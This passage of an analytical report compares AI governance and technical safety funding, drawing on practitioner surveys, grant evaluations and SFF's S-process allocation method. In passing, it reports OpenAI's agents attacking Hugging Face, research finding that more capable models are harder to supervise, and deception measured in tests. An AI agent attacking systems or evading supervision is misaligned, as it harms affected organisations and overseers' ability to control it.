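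State laws are harder for a president to remove, but they are not secure either. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), the administration's push for a uniform national policy threatens SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override the law.

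### Testing a claim of influence

Process tracing is a way of checking whether an organisation made a difference to a particular decision. An assessor lists what should be observable if the organisation's work mattered and what should be observable if it did not, then looks for both. The most useful observations would be likely in one case and unlikely in the other.

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) credits the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that Watney co-founded, with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". IFP works on science policy, high-skilled immigration and AI. The announcement gives no examples, so an assessor testing this claim would first ask for one decision that IFP is supposed to have changed. If the answer were a federal rule on AI, the assessor could look for the following.

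| What to check | If IFP's work mattered | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | IFP proposed the idea before officials drafted it | An official draft already contained it |
| Wording | The rule repeats unusual terms or numbers from IFP's proposal | The terms are common, or come from another group |
| Officials' accounts | Officials with no tie to IFP name it without prompting | They name other reasons or other groups |
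| Other advocates | Few groups asked for the same provision | Several did, with better access |
| Similar decisions | Agencies that IFP did not advise left the idea out | They adopted it as well |

Some of these checks provide much stronger evidence than others. Suppose unusual wording from IFP's proposal would appear in the rule 60% of the time if IFP had mattered, but only 5% of the time if it had not. Finding that wording would strongly support the claim that IFP mattered, because it would be 12 times as likely if the claim were true. A record of a meeting between IFP and the agency would support the claim only weakly. Think tanks meet officials all the time, so a meeting might be 90% likely if IFP had mattered and 60% likely if it had not.

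Coefficient Giving's statement is also weak support. The funder backed IFP early and was announcing that it had hired IFP's co-founder, and it might have written something similar about a think tank with only modest influence. The hire is better evidence that Coefficient Giving believes the claim, because Watney now oversees its work on US AI policy and a poor choice would damage that work. The funder may have good private reasons for its belief, but the announcement includes none of the facts in the table. The claim also covers all of IFP's fields, so proof that IFP had changed an immigration rule would not show that it had influenced AI policy.

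The public record on SB 53 allows a fuller test of whether the SB 1047 campaign mattered. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047, some of the same sponsors and some of the same provisions, as one would expect if the campaign had influenced it. The governor commissioned the experts' report when he vetoed SB 1047, which suggests that his work on AI legislation did not begin before the campaign or independently of it. This is good evidence that the campaign affected when and how California acted. It is weaker evidence of any single sponsor's effect, because the public record does not separate the sponsors' contributions.

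For some grants, the most important evidence may never become public. Longview's 2025 policy grants included support for bringing skilled people into government and for US-China discussions on AI and arms control. An assessor could track where the recruits went to work, but participants in the discussions may not want to reveal who changed their minds. Funders could make later tracing easier by asking grantees to record, before a decision, what they expect to happen without their work, since a dated prediction is harder to adjust afterwards than a memory.

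### The two records side by side

The two ladders have different steps, but their evidence can be lined up roughly as follows.

| Stage | Technical safety work | Governance work |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Papers, tests and software | SB 1047; policy reports and draft rules |
| Adopted | RLHF across the industry; alignment tests in a decision to shelve a model | SB 53; the EU's rules; the executive order of 2023, since revoked |
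| Changed conduct | Large falls in misbehaviour in tests | Little public evidence; dozens of companies late with EU training summaries |
| Holds in real conditions | RLHF in everyday use; smaller falls in deception in realistic tests | SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack; no EU fine known |
| Lower risk | Arguments only | Arguments only |

Technical safety work has better evidence of changed conduct, largely because researchers can run the same test before and after they train a model, whereas they can't observe California both with and without SB 53. But a law binds every company within its scope, while a method that works in one company's study may never reach its competitors. The technical evidence is therefore stronger but concerns narrower changes, which is a reason not to compare the two fields by counting how many results reach each rung.

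Both kinds of work can take years to show results. Five years passed between the 2017 paper on human preferences and OpenAI's 2022 paper on language models that followed instructions. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing a law to having the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect. Technical work can also be very quick. Anthropic's automated researchers found useful training methods within 48 hours. A funder who judged all grants after one year would tend to favour technical projects with ready-made tests.

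Slow legislation is a particular handicap when AI advances quickly. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a voluntary agreement on the pace of AI development, with independent checks, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, they said. Wiener had said in February that it was too early to judge SB 53 after one month.

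Large successes are rare in both fields, which makes a short record hard to interpret. RLHF is far more widely used than the other methods traced earlier, and a few laws account for most of the visible governance results. If a funder backs five good campaigns, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a law, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59%. A single success would not prove that the funder had chosen well. Technical projects more often produce intermediate results, such as a method that reduces one kind of failure, so a technical portfolio can look more reliable even when its chance of an important result is no higher.

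Governance and technical safety work also each supply something the other needs. A law that requires developers to assess catastrophic risks can work only as well as the available tests, and most of those come from technical researchers. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing of models. The Illinois requirement for outside auditors should, in turn, create paying customers for groups that can test models. Without such a law, those groups depend on donors and on developers' willingness to give them access.

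The Hugging Face attack led to more exchanges of this kind. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, so a technical result became legal evidence. This could also increase the reluctance to publish that Strauss and colleagues described. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. If the legislature agreed, developers would need reliable monitoring methods, and research on AI control would become more valuable.

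This dependence makes it easy to count the same benefit twice. Suppose a new test would do 2 units of good without a law requiring it, the law would do 1 unit without a good test, and together they would do 10. The test then adds 9 units if the law already exists, and the law adds 8 if the test already exists. A technical funder could honestly claim the 9 and a governance funder the 8, for a total of 17 units when the test and the law together produced only 10.

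## Asking practitioners for exchange rates

A law and a training method have no common unit, so a funder cannot work out how much of one to give up for the other by tracing what each has changed. Funders can instead ask people who work on AI risk for an exchange rate, such as how many technical researchers they would trade for one policy expert. Two exercises, from 2022 and 2024, put governance and technical safety work on a single scale in this way. Both recorded opinions, and participants gave them before SB 53 became law and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

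Funders need to combine an exchange rate with prices before they can use it to set a budget. If a policy researcher is worth 0.7 technical researchers, adding a policy researcher is the better purchase only if it costs less than 70% as much as adding a technical researcher.

### One technical researcher as the unit

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (Alexander 2024) reports the larger of the two exercises. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how they valued a list of goods. He received 61 replies and disqualified 11, mostly because respondents failed a comprehension question, leaving 50.

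Alexander used one additional technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS as the unit of value, because an extra dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums. One item on the list was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shares the respondent's values. At the median answer, the $1 million was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each.

Readers compared the medians in the comments, giving enough ratios to work out most of the scale. For example, five percentage points of improvement in US AI policy was worth 13 technical academics, and each academic was worth five researchers, so the policy improvement was worth 65 researchers.

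| Good | Value in technical researchers | At $125,000 each | How the value follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 | $87,500 | 65 ÷ 93 |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 | $125,000 | The unit |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 | Compared with the unit |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 | 65 ÷ 32.5 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 | Compared with the unit |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 | $1 million | $1 million ÷ $125,000 |
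| Exceptional policy person | 15 | $1.9 million | 65 ÷ 4⅓ |
| Large AI company's own policies, 5 points better | 20 | $2.5 million | 65 ÷ 3.25 |
| US AI policy, 5 points better | 65 | $8.1 million | 13 × 5 |

The figures are consistent: a journalist was worth 1.2 technical researchers and 1.7 typical policy people, which again makes a typical policy person worth about 0.7 technical researchers. The dollar figures are less reliable than the unit figures. Alexander called the dollar columns experimental and rounded the price of a researcher to $100,000, at which the improvement in US policy would be worth $6.5 million. He also warned that the median came from a wide range of estimates. The company figure is based on fewer answers because he added that question after some people had replied.

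The estimate that 93 typical policy people are worth five points of US policy comes from dividing one median by another, so it may not reflect any respondent's view. Suppose three respondents value a policy person at 0.5, 0.7 and 2.6 units, and the policy improvement at 100, 14 and 65 units. The medians are 0.7 and 65, which gives 93 people. But the respondents' own ratios are 200, 20 and 25, with a median of 25. Alexander published the raw answers without names, so anyone comparing two goods can calculate each respondent's ratio first.

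Chance also matters in a sample this small. If 50 answers are sorted by size, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 18th to the 33rd. That interval assumes a random sample, which this was not. Alexander recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

### What a low price for policy could mean

One commenter, who admitted to being biased, called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The United States can make binding rules for all the leading developers and controls many of the key inputs to computer hardware, so the commenter thought it absurd to value five points of better policy the same as about $8 million for a good grantmaker.

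Part of the disagreement came from the phrase "5 percentage points". Alexander's form asked respondents to imagine all the AI policies the United States might adopt, ranked by how good they thought each was. The improvement would move the centre of that distribution from the 50th percentile to the 55th without changing its spread. One reader first took "5%" to mean a 5% increase in the government's competence on AI risk, which would be almost nothing because he thought that competence was close to zero. After seeing the definition, he still preferred 32.5 video explainers because he thought policies near the middle of the range differed little from one another.

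His answer shows how much depends on the assumed spread. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th on a normal curve is a shift of 0.126 standard deviations. If value rises evenly along the curve, 65 units for that shift implies about 517 units for a full standard deviation, the step from a middling policy to one better than 84% of the alternatives. That is slightly less than the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's corrected count for 2025. On this reading, the median respondent looks less dismissive of government than the critic suggested, although that full step would still be worth only about $65 million. A respondent who thought government just as important in principle, but thought the likely policies were ten times closer together, would have given 6.5 units for the same five points.

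Another commenter mostly agreed with the objection but argued in defence that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by five points. If so, the grantmaker's $8 million is worth at least as much as the improvement, however valuable the improvement is. A low dollar figure could therefore mean that respondents thought policy mattered little, which would be a reason to spend less on governance, or that they thought it was cheap to improve, which would be a reason to spend more.

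The people on the list were also hard to compare across the two fields. A commenter pointed out that most technical researchers have around five years of combined research and work experience, whereas one policy category was far less qualified and the other far more. The list had no one who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates but had no special connections. The commenter would have valued one such person above ten of the typical policy people, and valued those typical people at less than half the survey's median. The 0.7 therefore compares a fairly junior policy worker with a more experienced technical one, and is little help in comparing two candidates of similar seniority.

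In the survey, an exceptional policy person was worth about 21 typical ones, so picking the right candidate could matter more than picking the right field. The same is probably true of technical research. One commenter said people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### Average researchers and the next one

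Alexander asked about the value of a typical graduate of the training programme, but a funder who expands the programme pays for marginal ones. Someone who appears to work with MATS wrote that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which implies a cost of about $20,000 to $25,000. If that estimate is taken literally, $1 million would add 40 to 50 researchers, although the respondents considered $1 million equal in value to only eight.

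Other readers objected that the last person admitted would probably be less able than the typical graduate, and that most trainees have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours studying the subject, often with help that others funded. The defender of MATS replied that mentors choose trainees by their own criteria, so the programme doesn't fill places from a single ranking. An extra place may also let a new mentor take part.

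The cost per additional person, discussed earlier for training programmes, explains how both prices could be right. If only one extra trainee in five becomes a researcher because of the programme, then at $20,000 to $25,000 a place, each additional researcher costs $100,000 to $125,000, and the programme is no longer a bargain. If the share is one in two, each costs $40,000 to $50,000, which is still very good value by the respondents' own standards. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of this share.

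The same distinction may explain why respondents rated a typical journalist above a typical technical researcher. One reader suggested that journalists covering AI were so scarce that an extra one still added a lot. A respondent who reasoned this way was comparing the marginal value of a journalist with the average value of a researcher.

### Experience and opinion

Alexander separated the responses by technical and policy experience and found that the answers did not change enough to be interesting, although one might expect each group to favour its own kind of work. Weighting respondents by their experience, or by how much he respected and trusted them, made no important difference either.

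Respondents' disagreements nevertheless followed a pattern. A reader reanalysed the data without two questions that Alexander had added late, and found three clusters of answers: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Respondents who valued one policy option highly tended to value the other policy options highly too. The reader thought this showed that people had answered meaningfully, but not that their values were right.

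These results suggest that respondents already had a general view about which kind of work helps, and that their job experience did not determine it. Having equal numbers of policy and technical staff on a panel is therefore a less promising remedy, because the panel could still lean heavily to one side. It would be better to also ask members how they think AI risk can be reduced, and to report the exchange rates separately for people with different views.

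### Six researchers and nine grants

Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried a more careful method in 2022 with far fewer people. He chose six researchers whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. They estimated the value of the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. By then the grants were about four years old, so some of their results were visible.

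Sempere specified the quantity better than Alexander had. He asked participants to estimate each grant's counterfactual value after the fact, relative to the other grants. The estimates left out cost, so finding the return per dollar would require dividing each grant's value by its size.

Participants first used an app that showed them two grants at a time. They entered a range for how many times more valuable one was than the other, and the app combined the comparisons into a single scale. It was designed to do this even when the comparisons were inconsistent. For example, someone might judge grant A three times as valuable as B and B four times as valuable as C, which implies that A is 12 times as valuable as C, but then judge A only six times as valuable as C when comparing them directly.

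The second method arranged the comparisons in a tree. Participants compared the grants in each category with one reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a larger unit, one year of work by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences. One participant guessed that a year of his work reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) by 0.03%. That guess could in principle be used to convert every grant's value into an amount of risk reduced, but all the results would then depend on it.

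The two methods often gave incompatible answers for the same grant and the same person. Participants stated 90% confidence intervals, ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. If two intervals for the same value don't overlap, at least one must be wrong. Someone whose intervals were right 90% of the time would produce a wrong one in at most 20% of pairs, so intervals that don't overlap should be uncommon. Sempere was surprised by how many he found. The participants were far less certain than their ranges suggested, or they understood the two tasks differently.

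Participants then saw both sets of their own results and gave a best guess. One participant assigned 71% of the value of all nine grants to a single governance grant, which funded research by GovAI at the University of Oxford on the global politics of AI. The same participant assigned 21% to a grant to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov, and about 8% to the other seven combined. Several others also gave most of the value to one grant, and many thought some grants had achieved almost nothing. Participants disagreed about whether grants could have done harm.

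The 71% is one person's view of one governance grant. The return per dollar it implies depends on the grant's share of the money. If the Oxford grant received 10% of the money, it would have returned about seven times the average per dollar, but if it received 71%, its return would have been average. Even a very high return in 2018 would not show what GovAI or another governance group could do with another dollar now.

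### Agreement after an hour's discussion

About a month after the first estimates, the group met for an hour to discuss the grants they disagreed on. One participant missed the meeting and read the notes instead. Each participant then gave new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants. Some found this less painful than comparing grants in pairs.

Sempere describes the new estimates as mostly in agreement. The six 90% intervals for the Oxford grant were 0.1 to 1,000, −16 to 54, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90, and all of them contain the values from 48 to 54. But this overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because an interval as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost any estimate. The participant who gave 48 to 90 was confident that the grant had produced about half of the value or more, whereas the one who gave −16 to 54 thought it might have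 produced none or even done harm.

The discussion may have helped people share what they knew about particular grants. It may also have led them to follow the most confident speaker. Sempere accepts both explanations and treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. One participant attributed the agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants, not to the pairwise comparisons.

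Averaging several people's estimates is less informative when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* people are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives their average the same weight as that of *n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]* independent people. With a correlation of 0.8, six people count as only 1.2. The correlation in this group is unknown, but an hour of discussion could easily have raised it. Sempere suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants, which would show whether the result depended on who took part.

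Participants also read a briefing before the exercise, in which Sempere summarised the grants and gave some of his own opinions. Some complained about the opinions, while others found them useful. He later said he would keep to facts at first and share any opinions only after people had made their own estimates. A reader also found apparent errors in the final results, including a grant for which one participant's median value was 35 but their interval was 250 to 320.

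The whole exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or a few hours per grant, which is little time for evaluating grants of tens of millions of dollars. Sempere still recommends slower methods for important decisions, and he separately calculated GovAI's effect on risk step by step.

### Surveys since 2024

Newer surveys cover parts of the question, but none gives an exchange rate. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research. The experts favoured tests for dangerous capabilities, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents. Unlike Alexander's dollar figures, the separate ratings show whether experts think an area is unimportant or just hard to improve. But the list included no governance work, so the results can help funders divide a technical budget but not decide how large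 it should be.

A survey from February 2026 did include both governance and technical safety. It covered people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Respondents chose up to three of 14 subfields that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15% (about nine people) chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations.

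If respondents had picked three subfields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one, so technical research did worse than chance. Offering several governance options increases the total votes governance can receive, but it does not explain this result, because anyone who favoured technical research could still have chosen it.

This is the most recent direct evidence of practitioners' views, and it favours governance at the margin. It is consistent with Alexander's 0.7. A typical technical researcher could be worth more than a typical policy person even if the next dollar does more good in policy, perhaps because technical research already has more money. The surveys also had different respondents and were two years apart, so opinions may have changed. One respondent noted that the answer depended on who was giving the money and how.

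The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into particular dangers, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight preference for less. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. A critic pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed total, so that supporting one cause meant cutting another, while others may have wanted the total to grow. As with Alexander's "5 percentage points", people who agreed on the facts could therefore give different answers.

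Critics also objected to the choice of respondents. One estimated that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and noted that the organisers had highlighted essays in favour of some of the priorities that later did well. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. The essays broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than money. If so, a funder's next dollar may buy less in both fields than an exchange rate between people suggests, because there may be nobody suitable to hire.

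### Whose opinions, and how to check them

Respondents to all of these surveys came through a blog, a circle of colleagues, a conference or a similar network. None of the organisers tried to sample the legislators who vote on AI laws or the managers who decide which safety methods a developer uses, although both groups could say which outside work had influenced them. People in one network also read the same essays and may share the same mistakes. By the formula above, 50 respondents whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones, so recruiting another 50 from the same blog would add very little.

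People in such networks can also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two surveys, one of about 125 alignment researchers and one of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement's members predicted that others would rate AI risk's promise as a cause at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the actual average was 3.84. Alignment researchers wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, though they accurately predicted which technical approaches their colleagues preferred. AE Studio did not ask them to compare those approaches with governance, so we don't know whether they would have predicted their colleagues' views on that accurately. A respondent who answers a hard question by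 deferring to the supposed consensus may therefore report an opinion that few people hold.

The choice of unit may influence the answers. Alexander's respondents valued everything against one technical researcher, and people who are unsure may stay close to the number they start from. An organiser could test this by giving half the respondents a policy researcher as the unit instead. If the group using the technical unit valued a policy researcher at 0.7 technical researchers, the other group should value a technical researcher at about 1.4 policy researchers. An answer far from 1.4 would mean the rate partly reflects how the question was asked.

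A harder problem is that nobody has checked any of these exchange rates against results. Sempere chose old grants so that participants could use hindsight, but their first estimates still varied widely. Someone discussing his experiment proposed asking assessors to predict, before a grant is made, how they will value it afterwards. Funders could do this now to test whether assessors can predict their own later judgements, although those judgements might still be wrong about the effect on risk.

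Forecasts of observable steps would provide a stricter test. An organiser could ask each respondent for an exchange rate and for the chance that a particular bill passes within two years, or that a developer adopts a particular safety method. The usual penalty is *(p − o)²*, where *p* is the stated chance and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the bill passes, a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 and a 20% forecast gets 0.64. After enough questions, the organiser could give more weight to the people with the lowest average penalties. Alexander instead based his weights on experience, respect and trust, which a respondent can have without a record of accurate predictions.

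## Reading funders' choices as evidence

A grant is a more serious form of opinion than a survey answer, because a funder who gives $160 million to one organisation gives up everything else the money could have bought, while a survey respondent can name any exchange rate without giving anything up. Many funders also publish their reasons.

The shares of money that a funder gives to governance and technical safety are still a poor guide to where the next dollar would do more good. If a budget is divided perfectly, the last dollar does equal good in both fields, whether the split is even or nine to one. Funders' stated reasons can be more informative, as can the few published lists of where extra money would go.

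### Coefficient Giving's reasons for growing

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for making more and larger AI grants in 2026. First, AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive sooner than many experts expected, possibly within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in AI abilities, software-writing agents and developers' revenue growth. Second, new donors may soon bring much more money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder thinks a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

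Both are reasons to spend sooner, but neither is a reason to favour technical safety over governance. If powerful AI is close, a five-year legislative campaign and a five-year research programme both become less useful. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for AI that arrives within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates.

Staff time is still the funder's main limit, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Limited staff time can favour technical research, where very large grants are easier to find. In Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals, a typical two-year grant comes to at most $4 million, so spending $160 million that way would take at least 40 grants.

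Some technical grants also have a governance purpose. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that philanthropy should build safety expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He said that regulators could later hire the people it has supported, and that Redwood Research's work would not exist without philanthropic money. On this view, a grant to Redwood is partly an early investment in regulation, although a classifier would label it technical.

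### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, an organisation originally called Sequent, consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution is meant to pass a small part of the grant on to other researchers. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

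Resolution argues for funding alignment research now because the best AI systems can finally make real progress on theory, which offers more ways to check an answer than trying to raise a benchmark score. It also argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be only a few years away. In its view, developers are building it with far more money and faster feedback than academics or small nonprofits have, and donors can now afford to narrow that gap. Resolution plans to buy computing for AI-assisted reasoning and for small and medium experiments, but not for large training runs. It pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the shares that developers offer.

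Much of this case rests on the claim that theory is easier to check. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote the earlier warning about alignment tasks whose results are hard to check. If answers to many theoretical questions are also hard to check, extra computing will help less than Resolution hopes.

Resolution also compares alignment nonprofits with developers, not with governance groups. Its argument could persuade a donor that alignment research needs more money without showing that policy work needs it less. Resolution made this argument while announcing its grant and recruiting staff, so it had little reason to discuss better uses of the money elsewhere.

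The terms of the grant are more informative. Almost a third of the money depends on hiring and computing needs, which suggests that Coefficient Giving wasn't sure Resolution could use the full sum well. The grant is therefore strong evidence that the funder values this team, but weaker evidence that it expects the 160th million to do as much good as the first. Resolution also intends to look for evidence that alignment is hard. If it finds some, the main benefit could be a stronger case for restricting AI, which would be a benefit to governance.

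### A new head of US policy

Coefficient Giving also invested in governance in 2026, although this does not show up as a large grant. In July it announced that Caleb Watney would oversee its US AI policy work, government relations and Abundance & Growth Fund. Luke Muehlhauser's team, which previously ran US AI policy, now concentrates on broader AI governance and international policy. Watney is building a separate team of grantmakers, operators and policy entrepreneurs. He argues that AI requires capable institutions, many of which don't exist yet, and that philanthropy can help create them.

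When staff time is the scarcest resource, giving a field a senior manager and a new team is a large commitment. It suggests that Coefficient Giving expects to find good policy grants. The resulting money will appear in grant records only later, so a list of 2026 grants could understate how highly the funder now rates US policy. The hire is not enough to estimate by how much, because Watney's job also covers areas outside AI.

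### Other funders and an independent critic

Longview describes US policy advocacy as underfunded, which implies that advocacy groups could use more money well. That is closer to a claim about marginal return than anything in Coefficient Giving's update. Longview made the claim in an appeal for donations, but a private letter it wrote the same year supports it. In the letter, which turned down Green-Lowe's advocacy group, CAIP, Longview said that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Neither statement compares policy with technical research, which Longview also supports.

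Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, publishes a list of priorities for its grant rounds. Many are restrictions on AI, such as certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Others are constructive, such as safety specifications, controls built into hardware and AI that improves healthcare. Several of the restrictions would need technical work as well as laws.

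The list shows which results Tallinn wants, but not how much a given group could do to achieve them. One reader who shares his worries objected that labels would put little pressure on developers, that industry lobbying had made liability laws harder to pass, and that veto committees would have little power. A donor could accept all of Tallinn's goals and still think technical research was a better use of money.

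*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that funders should support more of one kind of technical work, conceptual research on alignment. Its author, who has advised donors and helped organisations raise about $2 million, thinks Open Philanthropy spent too much on model evaluation and on interpretability (research on how models work internally). The author believes much of this work cannot extend to AI far more capable than people. The author also favours hiring grantmakers who can judge conceptual research on its merits rather than by credentials.

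Green-Lowe studied many of the same funders and concluded that they spend too little on political advocacy. The two critics agree that the largest funder has the wrong mix but would move its money in different directions. They disagree because they have different theories of change, and the grant records alone are not enough to settle the disagreement.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes unusually close to asking about marginal return directly through its S-process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the process works, as do comments that someone who works with the software left on *An Opinionated Review*.

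1. Assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders, say which applications they want to investigate and disclose conflicts of interest. The others vote on whether anyone should stand aside.
2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing what each further dollar would be worth. The curve can fall or stay flat, but the software does not let it rise.
3. The software shows where recommenders disagree most, and they discuss those cases and adjust their curves.
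4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct further money.
5. An algorithm allocates the money, starting with the most valuable dollars and working down the curves.
6. The funder can make final changes.

In an invented example, one technical group and one governance group apply for funding from a budget of $800,000. The technical group receives *t* million dollars and the governance group receives *g* million. The first recommender values the next dollar at *10 − 10t* for the technical group and *8 − 20g* for the governance group. The second values it at *6 − 10t* and *10 − 20g*. Negative values count as zero.

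If the first recommender controls the whole budget, the first $200,000 goes to the technical group, whose next dollar is then worth 8. After that, the algorithm gives the technical group two dollars for every dollar it gives the governance group, which keeps the value of the next dollar equal for both. When the money runs out, the technical group has $600,000, the governance group has $200,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4.

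| Who directs the $800,000 | Technical group | Governance group |
|---|---|---|
| First recommender only | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| First directs $500,000, second $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Each directs $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Second recommender only | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Average of the two sets of curves | $500,000 | $300,000 |

The example assumes that each recommender takes account of what the other has given. The governance group's share doubles from 25% to 50% as the funder comes to trust the second recommender more, even though nobody has learned anything new about either group. In the second row, the first recommender values the governance group's first dollar at 8 but gives the group nothing, because once the group has $300,000 from the second recommender, the first recommender values its next dollar at only 2. A zero in a table of recommendations therefore doesn't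 mean that the recommender thought the group was worthless.

The last row works like SFF's "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated extra recommender that averages everyone's curves and gives each person equal influence.

### What SFF's published results show

In 2025, SFF had a main track with six recommenders, and a freedom track and a fairness track with three each. The freedom track focuses on preventing concentrations of power, and the fairness track on helping disempowered people. All recommenders could consider the same eligible applications, but their choices differed greatly.

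| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Encode AI | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |

SFF had expected the freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but the track's recommenders directed almost $14 million. They directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million each in the main track and $0.6 million each in the fairness track. If the funder had trusted the fairness recommenders more, MIRI would probably have received less and GovAI more.

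Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the freedom track's three recommenders. The results combine the choices of all three, so they do not show what he would have funded alone. He is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process and, according to Zvi, lets donors choose whose evaluations to follow.

Matching pledges make the 2025 totals harder to interpret. Under a pledge, Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Applicants who accepted one received a boost in the algorithm because the pledge could attract outside money, so an organisation could receive a larger recommendation partly because it was willing to raise money elsewhere. Matching pledges made up about 87% of MIRI's total and 92% of GovAI's.

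The most useful result for a donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of where more money would have gone. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives each organisation's allocation from an extra $5 million and from an extra $15 million. The difference between the two is what the organisation would receive from the last $10 million.

| Organisation | From the first extra $5 million | From the next $10 million |
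|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (advocacy) | $90,000 | $750,000 |
| GovAI (policy research) | $110,000 | $180,000 |
| Timaeus (technical research) | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| FAR.AI (mixed) | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| METR (model evaluation) | $220,000 | $990,000 |

Timaeus gets slightly more than the Action Fund from the first $5 million but less than half as much from the next $10 million. Both levels include governance and technical groups, so the simulation doesn't clearly favor either field. Part of the change comes from SFF using a different rule to divide the last $10 million among recommenders.

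These lists will also go out of date quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round and warns applicants that past funding does not guarantee another recommendation. For 2026, it added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so a new total for the whole fund would cover a different set of causes.

The S-process makes explicit how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as an organisation receives more money, and how much the funder trusts each recommender. Most funders keep these judgments private. The process does not show why a recommender chose a particular number. If the first recommender in the example multiplied every value by ten, their part of the budget would be divided in the same way. The curves can therefore rank uses of money, but they do not show whether any of them reduces risk much.

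The rule against rising curves can also misrepresent some projects. Suppose the governance group needs $300,000 to open an office in Washington and can do almost nothing with less. The group's next dollar becomes much more valuable as its funding approaches $300,000, but a recommender cannot draw a curve that rises. The $200,000 the group would get from the first recommender alone would be nearly wasted unless the funder corrected the result. A research group that needs a minimum amount of computing would have the same problem.

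*Lightcone Commons* has a rule that donors who want to fund the same organisation split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving away $9 million and another $1 million, and both support a $500,000 grant, they pay $450,000 and $50,000. These payments reflect the sizes of their budgets, so they don't show that the first donor values the organisation nine times as much.

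### The dispute over formal criteria

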